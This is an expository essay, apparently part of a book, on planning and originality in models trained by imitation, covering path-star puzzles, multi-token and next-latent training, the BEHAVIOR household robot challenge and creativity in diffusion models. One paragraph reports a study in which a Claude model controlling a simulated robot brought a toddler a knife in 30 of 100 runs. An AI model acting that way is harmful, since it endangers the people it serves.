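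Multi-token prediction gives the network several outputs, or heads. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second head the one after that, and so on. With *k* heads and a text *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$L = -\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the probability that head *m* gives to the token *m* places ahead. In the earlier puzzle, a network with four heads that has read only the graph and the central node 7 must predict 44, 12, 80 and 31 all at once. The last is a copy of the goal and 80 is one lookup away from it, so the network gets practice with the easy parts of the backward search at the moment it needs them. Developers can discard the extra heads after training and generate text one token at a time as usual.

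Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that two prediction heads were enough to solve every two-arm puzzle after training on half a million examples, while next-token prediction stayed at 50%. To find out why, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a smaller puzzle. The first layer has to find the goal, and the second has to find the node that points to it. In next-token training, neither operation is useful until the network has learned the other. The second head has to predict the goal, so training it makes the first layer learn to find the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the node that points to it. An eight-layer transformer trained on five-arm puzzles showed the same pattern.

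Huang and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which every node branches, so an earlier node never determines the next one. With that cheat unavailable, next-token prediction improved as data and network size increased, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Its advantage must therefore come partly from something other than blocking the cheat.

Extra heads are not always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a network with four heads failed on a five-arm puzzle, while one that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved it perfectly. Ranking is easier than predicting the exact token at each distance, and Frydenlund had also found that it worked better than other ways of predicting several nodes at once.

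Training a network to predict further ahead may also help it join routes it has seen separately. If the recordings show how to get from A to B and from B to C but never from A to C, a network trained on next-token prediction often fails to connect A to C. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which accuracy fell from over 90% to about 60% when a network had to bridge a gap of two edges. Their analysis of a simplified transformer shows that predicting the node after next can teach it that C is reachable from A. This training can also teach it edges that don't exist, but they found that the benefit outweighed the harm.

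*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes latent lookahead, in which the network feeds its internal state back into itself several times before writing a token. Training matches each of these hidden steps to one of the coming tokens, and the steps can revise one another, so the network can take later tokens into account before it writes the current one. In a Sudoku, for instance, the first empty cell might take a 1 or a 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1, but a network that writes its answer cell by cell has to fill the first cell before it reaches the later one. Unlike the extra heads, the hidden steps also require more computation when the trained network is in use.

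Next-latent prediction trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the transformer computes at each position and uses to derive the probabilities of the next token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small second network that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. Since the next state has to support the prediction after it, and so on, the current state comes to hold information about the distant future. Teoh and colleagues prove that if training succeeded perfectly, each hidden state would contain everything in the past text that helps to predict the rest.

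Their method solved close to 100% of the original path-star puzzles on graphs with two, five and seven arms, with only 200,000 examples. The next table compares next-token prediction with each addition on other planning tasks.

| Task | Added training | Next-token only | With addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Multi-token | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Countdown | Next-latent | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| 3-SAT | Multi-token | 10.4% | 87.5% |
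| Sudoku, 4×4 | Latent lookahead | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | Latent lookahead | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Mazes | Latent lookahead | 18.5% | 21.5% |

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 90, 8, 20 and 50, one way to make 24 is 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In 3-SAT, the player must make a set of logical conditions true at once. In either game, a poor first choice can rule out a correct answer. The two Countdown rows in the table come from different experiments, and their next-token scores differ by more than either method gained over next-token prediction, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Teoh and colleagues also tested multi-token prediction in their own set-up, where it scored 57.3%, almost as high as next-latent prediction.

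Teoh and colleagues also found that most of the false arithmetic in Countdown answers came in the last equation. After 90 × 8 = 720 and 50 + 20 = 70, for example, no correct equation reaches 24, and a network may write 720 ÷ 70 = 24 because recorded solutions always end with the target. The network has learned what a finished plan looks like without learning to check early on that the plan can work. Next-latent prediction made such errors less common.

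The hidden steps in latent lookahead did more than add computation. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while a two-layer network with latent lookahead solved 93.5%.

Results on ordinary language are much weaker. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, next-latent prediction raised the average score on eight standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to two small pretrained models and found no overall improvement on mathematics and logic. The models were small, and the tests may have required little planning. So far, the large gains have come from puzzles in which the first step depends heavily on the last.

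Another approach drops the fixed order of prediction. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks on pairs of made-up names. After next-token training, a network could always recall the second name from the first but never the first from the second. A network trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of the text could do both perfectly. This training is closely related to how diffusion language models learn, and the researchers report signs that it also improves planning on a simple graph task.

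### Copying the search as well as the solution

Training examples can include the search that a finished plan leaves out. In the five-arm puzzle, the training text could read "31, 80, 12, 44" before giving the path. Each token would then follow from a single lookup, and ordinary next-token prediction would be enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is consistent with earlier proofs that networks can learn multi-step tasks when the examples spell out the intermediate steps. The original puzzle also includes those steps, but they come after the decision that depends on them.

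In 2022, Mengjiao Yang and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea called procedure cloning. Many demonstrators are programs that plan, for instance by exploring a map outwards from the current position. Behaviour cloning keeps only the action the program finally chose. Procedure cloning also records the intermediate computations and trains the imitator to predict them in order, followed by the action. If the demonstrator used a simulator to see where each move would lead, the imitator learns to predict those results too, because it has no simulator when it acts. Yang and colleagues tested the method in navigation, simulated robotics and games, and found that it helped imitators cope with layouts they had not seen.

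Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues applied the idea to Countdown in 2024. They wrote programs that searched for solutions, and turned each search into text, including the wrong turns and backtracking. A transformer trained from scratch on these searches solved about 25 percentage points more problems than one trained only on the best solutions, even though many of the searches were inefficient and some failed. The researchers later improved the model further by training it on its own successful attempts, which goes beyond imitation alone.

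A written search also gives the network more computation for harder problems. A decoder-only network has a fixed number of layers in which to choose the first node, but if it writes out its search, it can use all of its layers again for each new token. But the text can become long. A search that tries the five arms one after another, without being guided by the goal, visits three arms on average, while tracing back from the goal takes three lookups. The imitator also learns the demonstrator's search method, including its inefficiencies.

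Frydenlund reports that Abulhair Saparov and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers had more trouble learning to search as graphs grew, and that training them to write out a depth-first search did not solve the problem. In a depth-first search, the network follows one branch to its end before going back to try another, so it has to keep track of where it has been.

Human writing contains some records of search, such as rough work in a notebook or a forum discussion that starts with a wrong idea. When a program does the search, the record is complete, but the credit for the search method belongs to whoever wrote the program.

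### Evidence of lookahead inside trained networks

A network could look several steps ahead without writing anything down. The clearest evidence comes from networks that solve the path-star task by naming the right first node immediately. Each test graph is new and randomly labelled, so such a network must have connected the goal with the correct arm before it wrote its first token. The networks that Trainin and colleagues trained from scratch using only next-token prediction did this.

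The network's internal states also show some of the structure it used. When Trainin and colleagues grouped its representations of the nodes, the groups matched the nodes' distance from the centre much more closely than in the diffusion model. A map of distances is plausibly part of a plan, though not a whole one. The diffusion model could do without such a map by working backwards one edge at a time.

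Huang and colleagues trained transformers with multi-token prediction, and the backward search was visible in the networks' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text influences another. When the network was about to choose the intermediate node, its first layer focused on the goal. The matching network trained only to predict the next token showed no such pattern and failed the puzzle. These networks learned from recorded solutions alone, without any reward.

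GPT-2 Large, trained by imitation on web text and then on solved puzzles, also learned to look ahead, but only with Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless objective. This objective gave the model no hints about the path, so it had to work out the later nodes internally before it could produce the first. With ordinary training on the puzzles, the same model chose an arm at random.

The evidence from natural text is harder to interpret. Researchers often use a probe, a simple program that tries to predict later tokens from a network's internal state. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on short children's stories and probed them for tokens up to 20 places ahead. The distant tokens were easier to predict from networks trained with next-latent prediction than from those trained the ordinary way. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network planned those words. A story about a lost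 dog is likely to mention the dog again, so a probe could predict the word "dog" from a network that only keeps track of the subject.

The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) concludes that language models actively plan ahead, partly because they have internal representations of things that take several tokens to write, such as people. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Storing a person's name as a unit helps a network finish the name, but it doesn't involve choosing an early step for the sake of a later one.

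One of the best-known examples of learned lookahead is Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, but it learned from games against itself, so its lookahead is not a product of imitation alone. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied its network and found that it represents good future moves and uses them to choose its current one. In positions with a single clear best line, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

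In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal state represented words that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe, because changing the planned ending changed the words that came before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after next-token prediction, and the experiment did not test whether its base model plans in the same way.

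## Long physical tasks in robots and Minecraft

Suppose a robot has to complete 20 stages in a row and succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the task, it finishes about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). Raising the success rate of each stage to 97% would increase this to 54%. It would help far more if the robot could notice each failure and retry the stage once. With the same 95% chance of success on the retry, it would complete each stage 99.75% of the time (1 − 0.05²) and the whole task about 95% of the time.

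This arithmetic applies to every kind of agent, but imitators have particular trouble retrying a failed step, because skilled demonstrators seldom need to. An imitator may also lose track of which stage it has reached, or need a step it has learned at a point in the task where it hasn't seen that step used.

### Copying Minecraft players from video

Minecraft players gather materials to make tools, which let them gather better materials. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (Baker et al., 2022) tested how far an agent could get in this sequence by copying people. Many online videos show people playing, but not which keys they pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements.

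A network learned from these recordings to infer each action using the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. If a block of wood has vanished, the player was probably hitting it. The network then guessed the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to predict those actions from past frames alone.

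Both networks learned only from recordings, so the agent counts as trained only by imitation. It cut down trees, turned the logs into planks and used the planks to make a crafting table, a sequence that takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 1,000 actions. After more cloning on recordings of the early game, it could also make wooden and stone tools.

OpenAI then trained the agent further with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes people more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to make. The agent made one in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Training with the same reward achieved almost nothing when it started from a network that had not imitated anyone. When training started from a version of the agent without the extra imitation training on early play, progress stopped at smelting iron, probably because that version smelted iron too rarely for the reward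 to reinforce it.

Imitation therefore made the agent capable enough for trial and error to work, and training with a reward then took it much further than imitation had. The experiment doesn't show how far imitation alone could go. The network had only about half a billion parameters, and later robot policies have improved a good deal without any reward.

### The BEHAVIOR household challenge

Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* sets 100 household tasks in a simulator and supplies 20,000 recordings (1,950 hours) of people operating the simulated robot remotely. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has a wheeled base, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists. People took about six minutes per task on average, and the robot gets one and a half times as long. The Q-score for a task is the share of its goal conditions that the robot has met by the end, and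 full success requires meeting all of them.

The first challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks, and ten of the 18 entries on Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* fully succeeded in less than 2% of attempts. The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), describe their entry in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*. They took π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images into robot movements, and trained it further on the challenge's recordings. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) built on this work for the second challenge, as they describe in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, came second that year with a system built on Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model that predicts video as well as actions.

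The table lists policies whose robot training used only recordings of people separately from systems that also learned in other ways. The 2026 winner's scores come from the private test scenes, and all other scores come from the public ones.

| Entry | Learning beyond human recordings | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (50 tasks) | None | 0.26 | 11% |
| 2026 ninth place, learned policy alone | None | 0.39 | – |
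| 2026 second place, base policy | None | 0.43 | 21% |
| 2026 second place, full system | Successful robot runs | 0.61 | 41% |
| 2026 winner | Trial runs by coding agents | 0.68 | 48% |

On the 50 tasks that both challenges shared, Larchenko and colleagues' policy improved from 0.26 to 0.37 within a year, although the 2026 rules allowed less time. It still learned only from demonstrations. In 2025 the network's loss was still falling at the deadline, so the team trained it for longer, and they also added tasks and fixed bugs. The 2025 result was therefore partly limited by that training run rather than by imitation itself.

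He and colleagues improved their base policy with adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a network for a group of tasks. They trained the adapters partly on successful robot runs by *Openpi Comet*, the 2025 runner-up. Choosing runs by their outcome introduces a reward, so this is no longer pure imitation. These adapters raised full success only from 21.3% to 26.9%. Much of the remaining gain came from picking the best set-up for each task, adding adapters for single skills and changing how the robot carried out its predicted movements, so learning from success explains at most part of the improvement. *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports a Q-score of 0.25 in the competition and 0.35 after further work.

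The 2026 winner, a team from Huawei, relied on coding agents. According to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents studied the tasks and some demonstrations, wrote programs to control the robot, watched videos of the results and revised the programs. The final system chose between these programs and a learned policy. Its 48% is evidence of what the robot's body and sensors allow, but not of what imitation alone can achieve.

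Average scores also hide large differences between tasks. The 2026 policy of Larchenko and colleagues scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight. In 2025, the team found that task length was not a fundamental obstacle. The robot was less likely to fully succeed at longer tasks, as expected from the opening arithmetic, but it could still earn substantial partial credit on them. The tasks with zero success usually contained either one very precise movement that human operators often failed too, or a sequence slightly too strict for the policy to follow.

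Many failures also come from unreliability. He and colleagues found that 79.5% of test scenes ended in full success at least once across all their runs and set-ups, compared with about 41% for a single set-up. No single robot could achieve the higher figure, because nobody can choose the best run in advance.

### Losing track of the stage

A robot that has just picked up a radio looks almost the same as one that is about to put it back. A policy that receives only the current camera images can therefore put the radio down before switching it on, or pick it up again after finishing. Larchenko and colleagues found such look-alike moments in many tasks. This resembles the problem with human pauses described earlier, but here a mistake can send the robot to the wrong part of the task.

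To fix this, they tracked progress explicitly. They divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the network to predict the current stage from the images. Single predictions are unreliable, so the program keeps the last three. It moves forward one stage if at least two of them are for the next stage, and back one only if all three are for the previous stage. The policy then receives the stage number as an extra input. In one run, the network predicted stage 9 while the robot was still lifting the radio, but this rule kept the program in the early stages.

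The measured benefit is modest. Full success was 25.2% when He and colleagues used stage numbers that advanced with the clock, and 26.9% when they used numbers estimated this way. The clock already provides a rough measure of progress, so the comparison probably understates the value of knowing the stage. On 24 tasks where particular steps occurred at predictable times, they got the stage from the skill the robot seemed to be performing, such as opening a door, which raised full success from 52.5% to 56.3%.

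How stages are defined may also matter. The 2025 winner cut each recording into slices of equal length. When Larchenko and colleagues compared those slices with written annotations of the steps, they found that on average only half the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step. For 2026 they built stages from the annotations instead. The policy can still act wrongly when the stage number is correct. In a book-packing task, the tracker had the right stage, but the policy sometimes reached for the books before putting the box in place.

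Ordinary memory can help with such ambiguities, but only if it reaches back far enough. The policy of He and colleagues received three views spread over two seconds, enough to tell whether an arm is rising or falling but not whether the robot switched on a radio a minute ago. The robot's movements also don't contain all the information about its progress. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot can complete the motions of washing a cup and still leave it dirty.

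### Recovering from failed attempts

The BEHAVIOR recordings contain few examples of recovery from mistakes. When an operator failed at a step, the simulator returned to the start of that step, the operator tried again, and the recording kept only the successful attempt. This made long demonstrations practical to collect, but an imitator trained on them would have seen almost no missed grasps, even where the operators often missed.

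In 2025, the robot often closed its gripper on empty air and then did nothing useful, because the recordings hardly ever showed a gripper opening again after a miss. Larchenko and colleagues added a hand-written rule that opened the gripper if it was fully closed at a stage where it had never fully closed in the recordings. This roughly doubled success on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. The rule worked because the robot could already try again once its gripper was open.

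A more general fix is to record recoveries and train on them. Larchenko and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state during the policy's own runs, restored a state from shortly before or after a failure, and had a script or a human operator demonstrate a recovery. Like DAgger, this method uses no reward but falls just outside pure imitation.

The gains were encouraging but small. Scripted recoveries raised success at turning on the radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. For setting up a coffee station, the Q-score rose from 0.27 to 0.37 with 70 human corrections (about nine minutes of recording), but that difference could easily be due to chance. On a picture-hanging task, recovery data fixed the mistake it targeted, but this wasn't enough to solve the task. Writing scripts for 100 tasks would have taken too long, and the team never tested recovery data on the final policy.

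Policies trained on a single task did not try to recover from mistakes. The 2025 policy, trained on 50 tasks, sometimes tried, and the 2026 policy tried more often and with less hesitation. After dropping a beetroot, the 2026 policy picked it up and carried on. A likely explanation is that a recovery in one task is a normal step in another, since many household tasks begin with an object on the floor. The evidence comes from watching runs, and the newest policy had also trained for longer, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause.

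*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) supports the idea that variety makes an imitator more robust. The team trained diffusion policies by imitation alone, some on demonstrations of many tasks and others on one task each. It compared them in randomised, blind trials so that testers could not set out the objects more carefully for a policy they favoured. The policies that had first learned many tasks succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and needed only a fraction of the data to learn complex new tasks.

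Results from private companies are similar but harder to interpret. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that humanoid robots made by the company Figure completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The trials involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. The human data made a large difference, but it is unclear whether the robots learned by imitation alone.

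Better demonstrations can also help without any change to the imitator. In *OneDemo*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to adapt one successful recording to new positions of the objects. The program chose when each part of the movement should end and how to shift it. On nine simulated two-armed tasks, clones trained on the adapted recordings succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for clones trained on the same number of recordings from an older generator. But the program that adapted the recordings learned from a reward for success, so the improvement is partly due to that reward.

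In November 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a model called π\*0.6 on its robots' own experience. The robots started with a model that had learned mostly from demonstrations and attempted real tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, while people corrected some of their mistakes. A second network learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing, and the training program used these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The model learned to produce either kind of action on request, and the company then always requested the better kind.

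On some of the hardest tasks, the later training more than doubled the number of tasks the robots completed per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. This training added human corrections, recordings of situations the robots had got themselves into, and judgements of success to imitation at the same time, so the gain cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

Speed matters for recovery too, because each new attempt uses up part of the time limit. The BEHAVIOR teams had their robots carry out the predicted movements faster than people had moved in the demonstrations. With one such method, He and colleagues cut the average time for successful runs on 60 tasks to 211 seconds, compared with 313 seconds for people demonstrating the same tasks.

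### Familiar steps in a new order

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, argue that current imitation methods reproduce whole sequences but do not learn how to recombine the parts. They separate three failures that a single success rate would not distinguish: an agent may be unable to carry out a step, to put known steps together, or to adapt a combination to new conditions. They propose measuring how far a test can depart from the training examples before the success rate falls below a chosen level. For a robot that stacks blocks, one could separately measure the effects of changing the colours, adding more blocks and changing the order.

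Their article is a proposal without experiments, and the BEHAVIOR results only partly support it. Larchenko and colleagues describe a robot that skipped an early step, arrived at a fridge with both hands full and could not open it. In the recordings, the operators had always had a free hand when they opened the fridge. The same policy once adapted to an exact order of events it had not been trained on. It put a trash bin down too early, then placed a can directly inside it instead of first picking the bin up again as usual.

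Between the two years, the policy's Q-score fell most for cooking bacon, from 0.76 to zero. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in all the training recordings. That probably contributed, but the policy also failed in the other three scenes.

BEHAVIOR tests policies on the same tasks as the recordings, with objects and starting positions moved. A policy could therefore do well without being able to carry out a new task made of familiar steps.

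Some errors in the order of steps had a simpler cause. In many of the 2025 recordings, the operator kept moving after completing the task. The imitator copied these idle endings, so it sometimes stopped before it had finished. For 2026, the team ended each recording when the task succeeded. On ten tasks reviewed in both years, wrong-order failures fell by about half. The team also changed the stages and trained for longer, so trimming the recordings may not explain the whole improvement.

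### Naming the next subgoal

A long task can be easier to manage if a model names the next subgoal and a second process carries it out. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 can do both with a single network. When asked to clean a kitchen, it first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements to carry it out. People have labelled the training recordings with subgoals, so the network learns to predict both the subgoals and the movements by imitation.

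He and colleagues used a separate network for the first part. It receives 32 seconds of the robot's joint positions and eight images from the head camera, and it predicts whether the robot is travelling or handling something, which skill it needs and which objects are involved. The program then switches to one of four adapters, for picking up, placing, opening or closing, each trained on examples of that skill from all 100 tasks. A rare task that involves opening a door can therefore benefit from the many recordings of people opening doors in other tasks.

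Dividing a task into subgoals creates a new way to fail, at the transition from one to the next. A robot may carry a dish to a cupboard but stop too close to the door to open it. Work by Rui and colleagues on BEHAVIOR, cited by He and colleagues, found that finishing one skill doesn't necessarily leave the robot in a position to begin the next. Demonstrations of the whole task contain this information, because the operators stopped where they could reach the door. An imitator that learns each skill from separate clips may lose it.

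### Predicting the future before choosing an action

A subgoal can also be an image of what the robot or player should see next. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes agents with two parts. The first predicts a state the demonstrator would plausibly reach a little later. The second, called an inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that leads from the current state towards that one. OpenAI had used an inverse dynamics model to label Minecraft videos, where the later frames already existed, whereas here the agent has to predict them.

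If *s* is the present state, *s*′ a later one and *a* the action, the rules of probability give

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, s')$$

Behaviour cloning learns the left side directly, and the two-part method learns the two factors on the right. With unlimited data and perfect learning, the results would be the same. The two-part method has an advantage because the second factor can be much easier to learn. Suppose players who enter a room go left or right equally often. The room alone leaves the action uncertain, but adding a view from further down the left-hand corridor almost determines it.

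Microsoft's researchers tested this in *Bleeding Edge*, a three-dimensional action game, with agents that received only the game's video, at 30 frames a second. After 15 demonstrations, the two-part agent succeeded 85% of the time, while the cloned agent levelled off at around 60%. Both methods learned only from recordings, but cloning needed 66% more data for comparable results in this game and two to five times as much in simpler two-dimensional mazes.

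In one test the player passes the same spot twice, going straight up a ramp the first time and turning right towards a bridge the second time. The two-part agent reproduced this reliably. But its first part, which predicts the future, still has to work out which visit it is, so the method can help only if that is easier to learn than the action itself. If the predictions are poor enough, they mislead the second part and the agent does worse than ordinary cloning.

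He and colleagues use a related idea on a much larger scale, with a base policy that predicts future images and actions together. They saw a large improvement when they switched to it from a policy based on π0.5, though the two models also differed in size and earlier training. They cite a more careful comparison, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction during training hurt a policy more than removing it when the robot acted. Much of the benefit may therefore come from what a network learns by predicting the future during training, as with the look-ahead training in the previous section, and less from predicting each outcome before the robot moves.

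### Separating planning from grasping and perception

Larchenko and colleagues watched failed runs on ten tasks and labelled the causes to find out which abilities the robots lacked. The next table gives the number of failures under four of the labels in 2025 and 2026. The numbers are not whole because the team divided a run with several causes equally among them. Another label covered seemingly random behaviour, which probably began when the robot entered an unfamiliar situation.

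| Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not pick up or place objects accurately | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order of steps | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

As full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%, clumsy handling came to account for about half of the remaining failures. Robots fell over or took a wrong turn early less often, so more runs reached the difficult grasp and other steps that require precision. The larger share therefore doesn't show that the robots became clumsier.

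Labels like these depend on judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that the cause of a missed grasp cannot be identified from the miss alone. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the object's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. The first is a failure of perception, but all three look similar on video.

Tests that isolate one ability give clearer results. Two recent benchmarks described by He and colleagues, Behavior-Skill and ManiUnit, start the robot partway through a task, so that earlier mistakes cannot cause the failure. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a benchmark that tests planning through long household tasks given as free-form instructions. The best agents tested, which used models such as GPT-5, met 59% of the goals but completed only 16% of the tasks in full. Their training went beyond imitation, so difficulty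 with long household plans is not limited to agents trained only by imitation.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both as descriptions and in a robot simulation. The models nearly always chose well when they read a description, but when they controlled the simulated robot they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, and these models were not trained only by imitation. Still, the comparison shows that an agent that chooses well from a description can fail when it has to perceive the situation itself.

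GPT-6 Astra and the learned policy of Larchenko and colleagues each controlled the same robot on 14 BEHAVIOR tasks. The policy's average Q-score was 0.11 and Astra's was 0.64. The team had picked tasks where the policy was weak and where, in most cases, Astra had already done better in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a random selection.

The gap also reflects differences other than planning. Astra practised each task beforehand, when it could save a scene, retry and check which goals it had met. It measured distances from depth images, which the learned policy did not use. A conventional controller carried out its commands and could place the gripper within a millimetre of its target in free motion. Most of Astra's remaining failures involved pouring, precise placement or other delicate control.

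An earlier version of the system comes closer to isolating the effect of a better planner. The learned policy had control by default, another model monitored for problems, and Astra took over for short recoveries before handing control back. The team found no gain attributable to these interventions. On two tasks that required attaching one part to another, the combined system scored zero in all eight attempts, as the policy had on its own. After each recovery, control returned to a policy that could not make the final, precise connection.

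## Producing original ideas

A joke or a research idea is worth much less if somebody has already thought of it, whereas a robot can tidy a kitchen successfully by doing the job the same way as every robot before it. People therefore often expect agents trained only by imitation to fail at creative work, because copying seems to be the opposite of creating.

Whether a model trained only by imitation can produce original ideas depends on what we measure. Quality is how well an output does what someone asked for, originality is how far it differs from the training data, and diversity is how far a model's outputs differ from one another. A model can have some of these without the others. If it writes the same good new joke every time, it lacks diversity, if it recites a thousand old jokes, it lacks originality, and if it produces random letters, its outputs are original and diverse but have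 no quality.

### Boden's three types

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. An idea is P-creative, or psychologically creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is also H-creative, or historically creative, if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out a known theorem alone has had a P-creative idea but not an H-creative one.

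Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did in describing the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new results that the rules of an accepted style or theory already allow. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, which makes new kinds of idea possible. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms when he proposed that benzene was a ring, and this opened up a large new field of chemistry.

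Even a small change to the rules permits something the old rules did not, so someone has to judge whether a change is deep enough to count as a transformation. Boden also notes that most professional artists and scientists, including those who make history, spend most of their time exploring.

Boden thought that combinational creativity, the easiest type for people, was the hardest for computers. A program can combine familiar ideas endlessly, but picking out the few combinations worth having takes vast knowledge of the world and its culture. The program JAPE made riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Even for such riddles, its programmers had to supply a network of more than 30,000 words, with their sounds and spellings, as well as rules for each type of joke. Language models now acquire much of this knowledge by imitation, so the obstacle is smaller than it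 was in 2009.

### Why a perfect copy would not be original

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 different poems. Its loss is lowest if it gives each one a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, per poem. If it gave half its total probability to poems that nobody has written yet, the loss would rise to ln 2,000, or about 7.6. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore only reproduce that data.

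A perfect imitator of a group of poets would write new poems, as the poets could have. But when a model is trained on only 1,000 of their poems, its training loss is lowest if it reproduces those poems. An imitator's originality therefore depends on how it generalises, meaning how it spreads probability over outputs it never saw in training.

Researchers have worked out this process most fully for image generators called diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and a network learns to estimate the originals. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little at each step. The network learns only from existing pictures and gets no reward, so this is a kind of imitation.

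Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from what a perfect network would do. Its best estimate for a noisy picture *x* is an average of the training pictures *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, …, weighted by the probability that *x* began as each of them:

$$w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x-\alpha y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert x-\alpha y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

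Here α is how far the original has faded at this stage, and σ² is the amount of noise. If *x* is slightly closer to one training picture than to the others, that picture gets more weight. The next step moves *x* closer still, which raises the weight again, until *x* is an exact copy of a single training picture.

Trained networks often produce new pictures. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two properties of convolutional networks, a common design for images. The first is locality, which means the network's estimate for each pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output.

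Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate that a network could make under equivariance, locality, or both. With equivariance alone, it could produce only shifted copies of the training pictures. With locality alone, it could combine parts of different training pictures, but each part would have to stay in its original position. With both, it could build a mosaic of small training patches, placing each one anywhere that it fits its neighbours.

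In the simplest example, the training set has two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could produce only those two. A network that sees only three-by-three patches can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. It can produce vertical stripes two pixels wide, because a pixel at the edge of a stripe shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch. It can't produce stripes one pixel wide, because only three of the nine would match. Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide and its left and right edges join up. If we divide it into 16 double columns and colour each one black or white, the network can produce every result. That gives 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, striped pictures from two training examples.

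The theory also predicts the pictures particular networks will produce. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. The formula required one measurement from the network, the patch size at each stage. For the best-matching network on each of four sets of small pictures, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

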